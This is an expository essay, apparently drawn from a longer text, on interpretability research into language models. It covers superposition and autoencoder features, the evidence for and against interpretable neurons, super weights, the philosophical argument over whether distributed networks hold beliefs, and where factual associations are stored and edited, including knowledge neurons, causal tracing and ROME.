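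The experiment with the bridge feature is good evidence that the direction affects what the model does, while a plausible label or an accurate reconstruction is weaker evidence. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 experiment by Korznikov and others in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several common tests. Autoencoders also miss features. Neurons may be better units of analysis than this history suggests, since Arora, Wu and colleagues find in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that feed-forward neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder features.

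### Features that are not single directions

A network often represents a smoothly varying quantity along a curve rather than a single direction, with neighbouring values at neighbouring points. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes such a curve in a model that decides where to break lines of text. An autoencoder divides the curve into many small features, which the paper calls a "complexity tax" on interpretation. The number of dimensions a quantity takes up can also depend on the model. *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models* (2026) found that the row number in a table took up between one and four dimensions.

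These curves affect behaviour. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), researchers moved a model's activations step by step along curves for quantities such as temperature, and the model's answers changed smoothly to match. In *Sky sphere representation in language models* (2026), Berdnikov and Liokumovich decoded a more elaborate shape, a spherical map of the night sky, from models of about 100 billion weights. The median error was as low as 12 to 21 degrees, which is rough but far better than chance.

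The results count against the simplest version of superposition, but they don't support the inspector's conclusion. If the model represents temperature along a curve, no single direction stands for temperature, but the model still represents it. Concluding otherwise would repeat the inspector's mistake, with directions in place of neurons.

### Networks without a part for each belief

In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) gave probably the best-known philosophical argument from the absence of such parts. (Connectionism models the mind with neural networks.) They argued that if networks with distributed storage are the right account of human memory, people don't have beliefs.

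On their account, the common-sense view is that beliefs are states that have a content, cause behaviour and are "functionally discrete". Being functionally discrete means that a person can gain or lose one belief at a time, and that one belief can be active while another is inactive. In their example, a butler claims to have stayed at a hotel and come back by train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel was shut at the time and that the train has stopped running. He could infer from either belief that the alibi is false. On the common-sense view, there is a fact of the matter about which belief led him to conclude that the butler was lying.

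Ramsey and colleagues then trained a network with 16 inputs, four hidden units and one output to judge 16 propositions, such as "Dogs have fur" (true) and "Cats have gills" (false). It learned them all and also gave the right answer for "Cats have legs", which was not in its training set. A second network learned the same 16 propositions plus "Fish have eggs". The two networks differed in many weights, but no identifiable part of the second one held the extra proposition. Ramsey and colleagues say that every weight in networks like these helps to store many propositions, so it makes no sense to ask whether a particular proposition played a role in a particular answer.

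Ramsey and colleagues argue more carefully than the inspector because they state the linking premise, that having a belief requires a discrete state of the right kind. If that is true and the network has no such states, it has no beliefs. They don't claim that human memory works like the network, only that if it does, people have no beliefs. Critics have disputed both premises.

Some deny that the ordinary notion of belief requires any particular internal structure. Bogdan holds that common-sense psychology is a practice of using and sharing information about other people, and that it doesn't assume any architecture of the mind. The philosopher Frances Egan, in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, adds that failing to find beliefs in the network wouldn't show that there are none, just as quantum physics doesn't show that there are no tables or chairs. This seems right for at least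 one everyday use of "believes". People ascribe beliefs based on what somebody says and does, and they don't withdraw them when they learn how the brain stores information. The Clouseau example is harder to dismiss, because people do ask which of two beliefs led someone to a conclusion.

The other premise, that such networks have no discrete states, is partly an empirical claim. Ramsey and colleagues conceded that a hidden, functionally discrete encoding would seriously undermine their argument, and in 1990 they could fairly say that nobody had given a reason to expect one. Superposition makes such an encoding much more concrete. In the two-neuron example, no neuron belongs to feature 2, yet there is a definite answer to whether feature 2 was active on a given input, and one can add or remove it by moving the activations along $d_2$. Templeton and colleagues did something similar with the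 bridge feature.

A feature is not yet a belief. The bridge feature, for example, stands for a thing rather than a proposition about it, and it is active only while the model processes a suitable input. Ramsey and colleagues had already rejected the proposal that beliefs are patterns of activation, because people keep their beliefs while they aren't using them. To meet their standard, a critic would need to find something discrete in the weights, which store what a network has learned even when it isn't processing an input.

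One can also accept their small network and resist the conclusion, because the argument covers only networks that compete with psychological theories, not networks that implement them. Four years earlier, Hinton and colleagues had thought it more fruitful to treat distributed representations as one way of implementing schemes with a separate entry for each proposition than as rivals to those schemes.

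### What follows from "there is no neuron for X"

Failing to find a Canberra neuron is very weak evidence that the model doesn't represent Canberra. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes superposition as useful when there are far fewer active features than neurons, and far fewer neurons than features. In that situation, most features can't have a neuron to themselves, so a search for a dedicated neuron would fail for most of the things the network does represent.

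If a network has no neuron for X, nobody can monitor X by watching one neuron's activation, and switching off one neuron is unlikely to remove X cleanly.

A layer has no information about X only if its activations don't depend on X in any way, as in the table, where the activations for "all three features" and "none" are identical. A simple probe's failure to find X doesn't prove this. Shi and colleagues give the example of a single neuron whose activation is the strength of one feature minus that of another. A linear probe on this neuron can never account for more than half of the variation in either feature, but if both features are rare, a probe with a ReLU recovers them almost perfectly. Even if a layer really has lost X, the model may carry the information in another layer or at another position in the text.

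The argument is sound where the code is known to be local, as in a language model's output scores, which have one score for each token. GPT-3 has no token for "Mia Müller", so it can't produce the whole name in one step, though it can produce it in four.

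## What a single neuron or weight shows

Suppose the inspector searches again and finds a neuron that responds strongly to passages about Canberra. This does not yet show that a text is about Canberra whenever the neuron is active, or that switching the neuron off would stop the model answering questions about the city.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, describes three conditions that would make a neuron a straightforward "blue" neuron. Its activation is large when the word is "blue" (response) and close to zero otherwise (exclusivity). Changing the activation also moves the model's output towards or away from things connected with blue, which is evidence that the network relies on the neuron to handle blue (use).

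Different inferences depend on different claims from this list. "The neuron is active, so the text is about Canberra" requires exclusivity. "The neuron is inactive, so the text isn't about Canberra" requires a strong form of response, in which the neuron reacts to every mention of Canberra. "Without this neuron, the model couldn't deal with Canberra" requires use, and also that no other component can do the same job.

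A neuron that responds to nearly every passage about a subject is easily mistaken for one that responds only to that subject. If the subject is rare, most of the passages that activate the neuron may be about something else. For example, say one passage in 10,000 is about Canberra, and a neuron is active on 95 per cent of those passages and 1 per cent of all others. In a million passages, 100 are about Canberra, and the neuron is active on 95 of them. It is also active on about 10,000 others, so less than 1 per cent of the passages that activate it are about Canberra.

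### Cats, sentiment and random directions

The "cat neuron" is probably the most famous early example. In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2012), Le and colleagues trained a network with about a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled frames from YouTube videos. They then searched it for the neuron that best separated cat faces from other pictures. At its best threshold, that neuron classified about 75 per cent of the pictures correctly. Always answering "no cat" would have been right for about 65 per cent, the share of pictures without cats.

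The result was striking because the training data didn't label any picture as a cat. But a neuron that misclassifies about a quarter of the pictures is far from exclusive to cats. Even perfect accuracy wouldn't show that the network uses the neuron, because measuring accuracy doesn't involve changing the neuron's activation.

Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever had better evidence for their "sentiment neuron" in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017). They trained a network to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews, and one of its 4,096 units tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on that unit alone classified film reviews from another dataset with 92.3 per cent accuracy, while a classifier using all 4,096 units reached 92.9 per cent. When they fixed the unit at a high or low value during writing, the network produced favourable or unfavourable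 reviews to match.

Fixing the unit is an intervention, so it shows that the unit can affect sentiment, but it is weaker evidence than it seems that the model normally uses the unit this way. The *Neuron Persona Library*, a website, lists the results of pushing each of the 442,368 neurons in the model Qwen3-8B up and down, one at a time, and asking the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. With neuron 271 of layer 7 pushed up, it answered that it was a smallpox virus. This doesn't show that the model normally relies on that neuron to identify itself. The pushes were very large, starting at 1.25 times the typical length of the whole list of numbers at that point in the network. The results show what a neuron can cause at that strength, which may have little to do with what it does on ordinary text.

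*Network Dissection* (2017), by Bau, Zhou and colleagues, replaced hand-picked examples with a count. In the image networks they studied, each unit has an activation at every place in the picture. They took the region $M$ where a unit's activation was in its top 0.5 per cent and compared it with the region $L$ that people had labelled as, say, a lamp. The unit counted as a lamp detector if

$$\frac{|M \cap L|}{|M \cup L|} > 0.04$$

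that is, if the overlap was more than 4 per cent of the area the two regions covered together. This is a low bar, and a unit could pass it while most of its strongest activity was on things other than lamps. "Detector" here means response, with only a modest amount of exclusivity.

Bau and colleagues also used the count to revisit a result from *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013). In that paper, Szegedy and colleagues collected the pictures that most strongly activated a single unit, and then the pictures furthest along a random direction in the same layer's activations. Each set seemed to have a theme, so they concluded that individual units looked no more meaningful than random combinations of units.

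Neurons line up with human concepts better than random directions do. If they didn't, finding a theme in the pictures that activate a neuron most would be no evidence that the neuron was special. Bau and colleagues compared the two by randomly rotating the axes of a layer, which keeps all the information but replaces each unit with a mixture of units. The number of different concepts detected by at least one unit fell by about 80 per cent. One reason to expect this in feed-forward layers is that the non-linear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' own axes different from all others. But, as *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) points out, an axis can be privileged in this way without having a single meaning.

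Random directions are also a weak baseline for judging neurons. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares neurons with principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, in AlexNet, a standard early image network. The principal components gave explanations that were more complete and easier for people to understand.

### Selective units and important units

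One might expect the most selective units to be the ones a network relies on most. Morcos and colleagues tested this in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization* (2018). For each unit they found the class of image with the highest average activation, $\mu_{\max}$, and the average over all the other classes, $\mu_{\text{rest}}$, and computed

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

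A unit whose activation averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity score of 0.8. In one experiment, researchers switched off units and measured how much the network's performance fell. A unit's selectivity had little or no relation to the size of the fall, so easily labelled "cat units" were no more important than units with no obvious meaning.

This is good evidence against inferring importance from selectivity, but much weaker evidence that a cat unit has no role in recognising cats. In a network that sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common classes, removing a unit could destroy all recognition of one class, with no other effect, and lower overall accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points. With ten classes, the drop could be as large as 10 points. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured classes separately in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*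 (2018), and found that removing one unit could badly damage accuracy on particular classes while barely changing overall accuracy. To test whether a network uses a unit to recognise cats, one has to measure how removing the unit affects accuracy on cats.

### Labels from the strongest examples

Researchers usually label a neuron, like an autoencoder entry, from the texts that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi and colleagues showed in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) that this method can mislead. They collected the top sentences for neurons in BERT, a Google language model from 2018, from four sources that included Wikipedia and a collection of books. A neuron's top sentences from one source often had an obvious common theme, but those from another source had a different and equally obvious one, so a researcher who used only one source would have confidently mislabeled the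 neuron.

Part of their explanation is that any one collection of text covers only a narrow slice of possible English. The other part is that sentences close together in a model's activations tend to be similar, so the most extreme sentences in almost any direction will have something in common. That would also account for the themes Szegedy and colleagues saw in random directions.

A label is more convincing if it lets someone predict what the neuron will do. In *Language Models Can Explain Neurons in Language Models* (2023), Bills, Cammarata and colleagues at OpenAI had GPT-4 write a label for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. GPT-4 then guessed the neuron's activation on each token of some text from the label alone, and the score measured how well the guesses correlated with the real activations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, scored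 0.8 or better.

Huang and colleagues put the labels with the highest correlation scores through two stricter tests in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023). The first tested response and exclusivity together by checking whether a neuron was active on all the texts its label described and no others. The second tested use by copying the neuron's activation from one text into the processing of another and checking whether the output changed as the label implied. Even these labels had high error rates in the first test, and their neurons had little or no causal effect of the expected kind in the second.

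### The recent case for neurons

The case for neurons became considerably stronger in late 2026. In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons in modern networks have understandable functions, and that the early evidence to the contrary came from awkward networks and weak tools. Cammarata, who now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had started OpenAI's project on automatic neuron labels. In that project, about 1.7 per cent of neurons were interpretable by the most generous measure.

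The estimate that people quote comes from preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a language model with public weights. Roughly 90 per cent of its "neuron poles" had one main function, about 7 per cent had two related functions, and 2 to 4 per cent had no clear explanation. A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation. In the gated neurons of many recent models, the activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs push the model's output in opposite directions. A neuron that is positive for one subject and negative for an unrelated one therefore counts as two poles with one function each. That seems a fair way to count, since the two signs have different effects in the network, but it means the estimate doesn't show that 90 per cent of neurons have one meaning.

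Cammarata also warns that the number of jobs a neuron has depends on the threshold for counting a response. A neuron for the *Titanic* responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Whether it has one job or several depends on how weak a response one counts and on what one considers the same job. Many of the apparently unrelated jobs developed from the original one. For example, one neuron detected the letters "iy" early in training, later "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

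The essay's evidence from image networks is in some ways more persuasive because it includes a controlled comparison. In InceptionV1, a network from 2014, researchers found a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Anthropic (2023) cited it as a reason to think that neurons are not natural units for human understanding. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata trained a version with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data, and found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. So at least some of the difficulty came from InceptionV1's design, not from neural networks in general.

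The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports more direct tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the expert neurons' activations at each step raised the model's loss (its average prediction error) by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents wrote a description of each neuron they examined. Using only the description, a judge model could predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. When the neuron was removed, activations simulated from the description repaired up to 73 per cent of the repairable damage.

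The simulation result provides the kind of evidence that was missing in 2023, because it connects the description to what the network does with the neuron. The 95 per cent figure is less impressive. Exclusivity usually fails on text that nearly fits the description, and the random text used for comparison will contain little of that. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated things. One responds to Colorado and, much more rarely, to tornadoes.

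Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, studied each neuron's output weights, the fixed list of numbers through which it contributes to the residual stream. They interpreted each list by the words and concepts it promotes, and tested these interpretations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the cases they sampled.

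In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, one neuron is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. By its inputs it looks hopelessly mixed. But the program is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron adds "John". An automatic description of when the neuron is active doesn't mention John at all. What activates a neuron and what it contributes are separate questions, and the old complaint that neurons respond to unrelated things was only ever about the former. (Someone who wanted to detect talk of the Gospels would still get false alarms from this neuron.)

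A small group of neurons can be both necessary and nearly sufficient for a behavior, within the layers tested. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) reports six neurons that a model needs to choose the article "an". Removing them changed the model's next-token probabilities on such prompts by a median of 4.99, measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. The change was only 0.053 when the six neurons were kept, along with four that are always active, and all the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers were removed. The method found no such group for many other prompts.

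Two replies to Goodfire give reasons for caution. The pseudonymous *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measures how many neurons 23 open models need at each token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9 per cent. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even if each of those neurons had a perfectly clear description, explaining a single token in the largest model would still mean putting together about 286,000 descriptions. Given what happened with BERT, testingthewaters (2026) is right to ask, in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, which texts Goodfire's results came from and whether they would hold for gibberish, jailbreaks or patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt.

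### Whether clean neurons rule out superposition

Cammarata says that superposition was the wrong explanation for the messy neurons in InceptionV1. This criticism applies to a strong version of superposition, in which a network that runs out of neurons puts unrelated things on the same neuron more or less arbitrarily. If the new estimates are correct, that version is wrong for most feed-forward neurons in the models examined so far.

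A weaker version holds only that features outnumber dimensions somewhere in the network. Clean neurons are consistent with this, and in the residual stream they practically imply it. In the smallest Llama 3 model, about 459,000 neurons write to a stream that has 4,096 numbers at each position, which allows at most 4,096 directions at right angles to each other. If most of the neurons contribute something different, their contributions must overlap, and the cleaner the neurons are, the stronger this argument is.

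Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, draws roughly this division, expecting something like superposition in the residual stream but not among the feed-forward neurons. Two of the reasons are that superposition everywhere would produce too much interference and that the residual stream needs compression much more than the neurons do. This is a reasoned expectation more than a finding, but it fits both sets of evidence better than the all-or-nothing positions do.

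Even if every neuron in a language model were clean, the lack of a Canberra neuron would not show that the model fails to represent Canberra. When Cammarata trained smaller versions of the image network, single neurons covered broader categories, such as all cars, while a larger network had separate neurons for several kinds of car. A language model might represent Canberra by combining broader neurons, just as a network can represent a green square with one neuron for green and another for squares.

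### One weight among billions

The opposite error is to argue that a single weight is too small a part of a model to matter, which wrongly assumes that importance is spread fairly evenly across the weights. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) found in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* that setting one particular weight of Llama-7B to zero made the model produce gibberish and reduced its accuracy on standard tests to guessing. Removing 7,000 other unusually large weights did far less harm.

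Such a "super weight" sits in the part of a feed-forward layer that carries neurons' activations back to the residual stream. It is one entry in one neuron's list $v$. Because both the entry and the neuron's activation can be very large, their product can put a huge number into one position of the stream, where it persists through the later layers. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the huge number by hand, the model recovered about 42 per cent of the lost accuracy, so much of the weight's effect, but not all of it, comes through that number.

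In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) repeated the removal in five models, at the positions Yu and colleagues had published, and all five collapsed. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between. OLMo-7B's perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024. The model's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so it was doing little better than picking tokens at random.

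In five other models they removed the weights with the largest values instead, and nothing measurable happened. They take this to mean that not all language models have the weakness. That may be true, but the experiment doesn't establish it. Yu and colleagues located super weights by the spikes they cause in activations and not by size alone, so the five models could have super weights among their smaller weights. The result does show that a large weight needn't be important. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) describes a related problem with inferring what a network does from its weights. Because features share the residual stream, a large effective weight can connect two components that are never active together on real text, which suggests a function that doesn't exist.

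*The Achilles’ Heel of LLMs* (Qin, 2026) reports that masking three to ten neurons is enough to destroy a model's ability to use language, and that these neurons cluster in the outer layers. Qin links them to super weights.

A model's failure without a particular weight doesn't show that the weight contains the model's knowledge. Yu and colleagues gave Llama-7B the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is". The intact model gave "cold" a probability of more than 80 per cent, but without the super weight its top choice was "the". Removing the weight made common words like "the" more likely in general, so the weight seems to help suppress them whatever the subject.

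Training experiments support the same conclusion. Subramanian and colleagues trained only the 4,096 highest-ranked weights of OLMo-1B on multiple-choice science questions. Accuracy fell from about 61 per cent to 26 per cent, roughly what guessing gives. When they trained the same number of randomly chosen weights in the same layers, accuracy rose to 64 per cent. Removing the super weight would also stop the model from naming any capital, not just Australia's.

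## Where a fact is stored and how it is recalled

Researchers studying where a model stores a fact usually pick one that has a short answer and must have been memorised. Given the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", even fairly small language models continue with "basketball". Many people called Michael or Jordan play other sports or none, so the model can't work the answer out from the name. Training must have put the association somewhere in the weights.

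### From a name to a person

The embeddings of a name's tokens contain rather little about the person. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, measured this in two early open models, GPT-2 and GPT-J. For each, they used about 1,200 prompts that the model completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by" (Apple). They took the list of numbers at some point in the network and applied the model's final scoring step to it, as if it had come from the last layer. Then they counted how many of the 50 highest-scoring tokens appear in Wikipedia passages about the subject, leaving out common words.

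The name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea consists of the tokens "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". Averaging the embeddings of a name's tokens gave only 4 per cent related tokens in GPT-2 and about 12 per cent in GPT-J. Using the best single token of each name gave an average of 19 per cent in GPT-2 and 29 per cent in GPT-J. At the last token of the name, the share of related tokens rose through the layers to nearly 50 per cent. For the American football player Joe Montana, the top tokens in layer 22 of GPT-J included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback".

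The last token of the name is a natural place for this, because it is the first position where attention can bring the whole name together. Most of what the model adds there comes from the feed-forward layers. When Geva and colleagues cancelled the early feed-forward contributions in GPT-2, ten layers at a time, the share of related tokens fell by about 88 per cent. Cancelling the attention contributions lowered it by less than 30 per cent. (The scoring step gives only a rough idea of what an early layer's numbers contain, so the exact percentages don't mean much, but the gap between these two is large.)

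Interpretability researchers have also studied this step in Pythia-2.8B, an open research model, using the names of 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football. For two-token names, they reduced the step to a few components. With Michael Jordan, for example, the first two attention layers copy "Michael" to the position of " Jordan", and five early feed-forward layers turn the combination into a list of numbers from which a linear probe can identify the sport. This simplified model gave the right sport for 86 per cent of a filtered set of athletes.

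After the equivalent of six or seven months of one person's full-time work, the researchers gave up on working out how the five layers look up an athlete's sport. No single layer or neuron performed the lookup. A probe for the sport became gradually more accurate on new athletes through the layers. This counts against the hypothesis that the first few layers scramble each name into a unique code and the later ones look the code up, because the probe should then do no better than chance until the lookup starts.

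They suspect there may be little left to explain. No rule connects Tim Duncan to basketball or George Brett to baseball, so a network has to memorise each pair separately, and nothing in training favours intermediate steps that a person would recognise. If they are right, someone who examines these layers and finds no recognisable part for Michael Jordan has learnt very little about whether the model has memorised his sport.

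### From the person to the answer

The model predicts the sport at the last position, " of", and only attention can bring information there from the name. Geva and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to the name over several neighbouring layers at once. In the middle and upper layers, this cut the probability of the right answer by up to 60 per cent. Blocking attention to the other words of the prompt cut it by 35 to 45 per cent, in earlier layers. So the last position seems to receive the question ("plays the sport of") first and the information about the person afterwards.

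For 68 per cent of the prompts in GPT-2, the model's final answer was the top token in at least one attention layer's contribution at the last position. At the name's position, the same answer had ranked only about 1,000th on average, so attention did more than copy the top-ranked token. Some of this selection depends on facts stored in the attention weights. In 30 per cent of the cases where attention supplied the answer (39 per cent in GPT-J), the weights of a single head linked one of the name's tokens to the answer. The feed-forward layers therefore don't hold everything these models have memorised about people.

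Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up the Facts*, found that several kinds of components in Pythia-2.8B contribute to recalling a fact, such as which sport a person plays. Some attention heads read mostly from the name and add the same attributes whatever the question is, so they raise the score of "basketball" even after "Michael Jordan is from the country of". Other heads read mostly from the question and, when it is about sport, raise the scores of many sports, whoever the person is. Mixed heads do both, and feed-forward layers also raise the scores of many possible answers. Most of these components couldn't give the right answer alone, but their contributions add up to it.

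A made-up example with two groups of heads and five tokens shows how this can work.

| Contribution to the score of | basketball | NBA | Chicago | tennis | golf |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads that read the name | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Heads that read the question | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sum | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

If these were the only tokens, either group alone would give "basketball" a probability of 31 per cent, tied with two other tokens, and both groups together would give it 65 per cent. Switching off the heads that read the question would therefore leave a three-way tie, even though those heads contain nothing about Michael Jordan.

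Chughtai and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it was among the model's top ten tokens, a generous standard. They also report preliminary signs that, in larger models, the heads that attend to the question depend more on who the person is.

### Newer models

GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia are small and old by current standards, and not all the details found in them carry over to newer models. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirms that early feed-forward layers are important in GPT-type models, but finds that factual associations in Qwen models are more concentrated in attention. Where one family of models stores facts is therefore weak evidence of where another does.

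Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream in seven families of open models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, a layer tends to cancel part of what the previous layer added, so the picture of layers steadily adding attributes also needs some correction. The cosine similarity of the two contributions averages about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated directions and −1 means exact opposites. If both contributions are equally long, the second removes about a fifth of the first.

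This cancelling happens on ordinary text and on nearly every token, mostly in the first two thirds of the layers. An attribute readable from the stream after one layer may therefore be partly gone after the next. Much of the evidence for steady enrichment came from GPT-2, one of the two model families without the effect. It is still unclear how much the cancelling matters for recalling facts, since it is most frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation.

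In *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts*, Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) still describe the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear. They construct feed-forward layers (also called multilayer perceptrons, or MLPs) that hold a chosen set of facts without retraining, rather than examining a trained model. This is good evidence that such layers can store facts, though training may produce a different arrangement.

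### Four meanings of "stored here"

Saying where in a network a fact is stored is difficult partly because "stored" can mean at least four things.

| Meaning | Typical test | How a positive result can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable from the part | Train a probe to read the answer from its activations | The network may not use the information |
| Necessary for the answer | Remove the part | The part may do general work that many answers need |
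| Sufficient for the answer | Restore the part in a damaged network | The rest of the network may still do much of the work |
| Editable at the part | Change the part to get a different answer | The change may override the old fact and leave it in place |

A clerk answers telephone enquiries from a card index and keeps a duplicate set of cards in a second drawer. Either card is sufficient for the right answer, so neither is necessary. At night the desk lamp is necessary, but it has nothing written on it. A stranger could read the answer from an old card in the wastepaper basket, where the clerk never looks. A colleague could change the clerk's answer without touching the cards by taping a note with "tennis" written on it to the telephone.

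A probe can learn facts of its own. If its training examples include Michael Jordan, it may memorise which sport goes with his name, so researchers have to test it on athletes who weren't in those examples. Probes also read activations, so a successful probe doesn't show where in the weights the fact is stored.

### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) tried to locate facts in individual neurons of BERT. The version they used has 36,864 feed-forward neurons, and they tested it on 27,738 facts, each phrased in several ways (for example, "The capital of Ireland is" followed by a blank). Let $P(a)$ be the probability of the right answer when a given neuron has activation $a$, and let $\bar a$ be its normal activation on the prompt. They gave the neuron the score

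$$\bar a\int_0^1 P'(\alpha \bar a)\,d\alpha = P(\bar a) - P(0)$$

The left side is their definition of the score, which they approximated in 20 steps, and the right side follows from it by basic calculus. The score is therefore how much the probability of the right answer falls if one switches off that neuron alone. They kept the neurons that scored at least a fifth of the highest score on most phrasings of the fact.

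"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" identified an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31 per cent. Setting neurons chosen by how active they were to zero lowered the probability by only 1.5 per cent.

Dai and colleagues adjusted their cut-off until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five, so their figure of about four is not a discovery. They also chose neurons whose removal lowers the probability of the correct answer, which partly explains the drop they measured. Their test on web text depends less on these choices. The neurons' average activation was 0.485 on passages that had mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Ireland and Dublin, before the researchers masked the answer, and 0.019 on passages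 that mentioned only the first half. This is evidence that the neurons respond to the fact and not only to its subject.

To replace a fact, "Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" subtracted the old answer's embedding from the output weights of neurons it had linked to the fact, and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer then ranked first in 34.4 per cent of cases, compared with none after edits to random neurons. Editing the linked neurons can therefore change the model's answer. But the edit itself supplies the new answer, so its success doesn't show that the neurons held the old one.

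Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the same method to grammar. In BERT it identified one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", about as precisely as it locates facts. Switching off the second neuron lowered the probability of plural words and also of "scattered", which isn't plural but often comes before plural nouns. Such changes rarely affected whether the model gave the grammatical or the ungrammatical form the higher probability, reversing the order in at most 5.2 per cent of cases.

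Niu and colleagues conclude that these neurons hold patterns of "token expression" and not knowledge. This seems right about the neurons, at least if knowing a fact means answering correctly however the question is worded. But the whole network could still know facts in that sense, even if four of its neurons can't. The grammar results don't show that facts have no location, but they do show that finding a few neurons with this method isn't evidence of anything special to facts.

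*Identifying Multi-modal Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers via Two-stage Filtering* (2025) looks for such neurons in models that handle pictures as well as text. It checks both whether suppressing the neurons removes the target knowledge and whether other knowledge survives. A method can easily pass the second check without passing the first. Suppressing the neurons chosen by an earlier method did the least damage to other knowledge, but it also removed less of the target knowledge.

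### Causal tracing and editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced a method called causal tracing, which runs the model three times on the same prompt. The first run is normal, so "The Space Needle is in downtown" leads to "Seattle". In the second run, the researchers add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, and the model usually loses the answer. The third run has the same noise, but they restore the list of numbers at one position and layer to its value from the first run. The effect of that list is

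$$P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise, list restored}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{noise})$$

Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the list at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 brought back 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward contributions at that token brought back up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

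This is a test of sufficiency that relies heavily on the rest of the network, since the words after the subject are intact and all the later layers work normally. It also locates activations rather than weights. Meng and colleagues then hypothesised that the weights of the middle feed-forward layers hold the association, and tested this by editing those weights.

Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats the output weights $W$ of a feed-forward layer as a lookup table. An input $k$, which represents the subject, produces the output $Wk$, which carries facts about the subject. To make the Space Needle's $k$ produce a new output $v$ that leads the model to answer "Paris", one can change the weights like this:

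$$W_{\text{new}} = W + \frac{(v - Wk)\,k^{\top}}{k\cdot k}$$

Multiplying $W_{\text{new}}$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. For another subject with input $k'$, the output changes by $(v - Wk)$ times $(k\cdot k')/(k\cdot k)$, so nothing changes if the two inputs are at right angles. ROME refines this formula with statistics from Wikipedia text to reduce interference with other facts. On a standard set of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 per cent of the time. Ordinary further training of one layer achieved 99.6 per cent, so success on this measure isn't unique to ROME.

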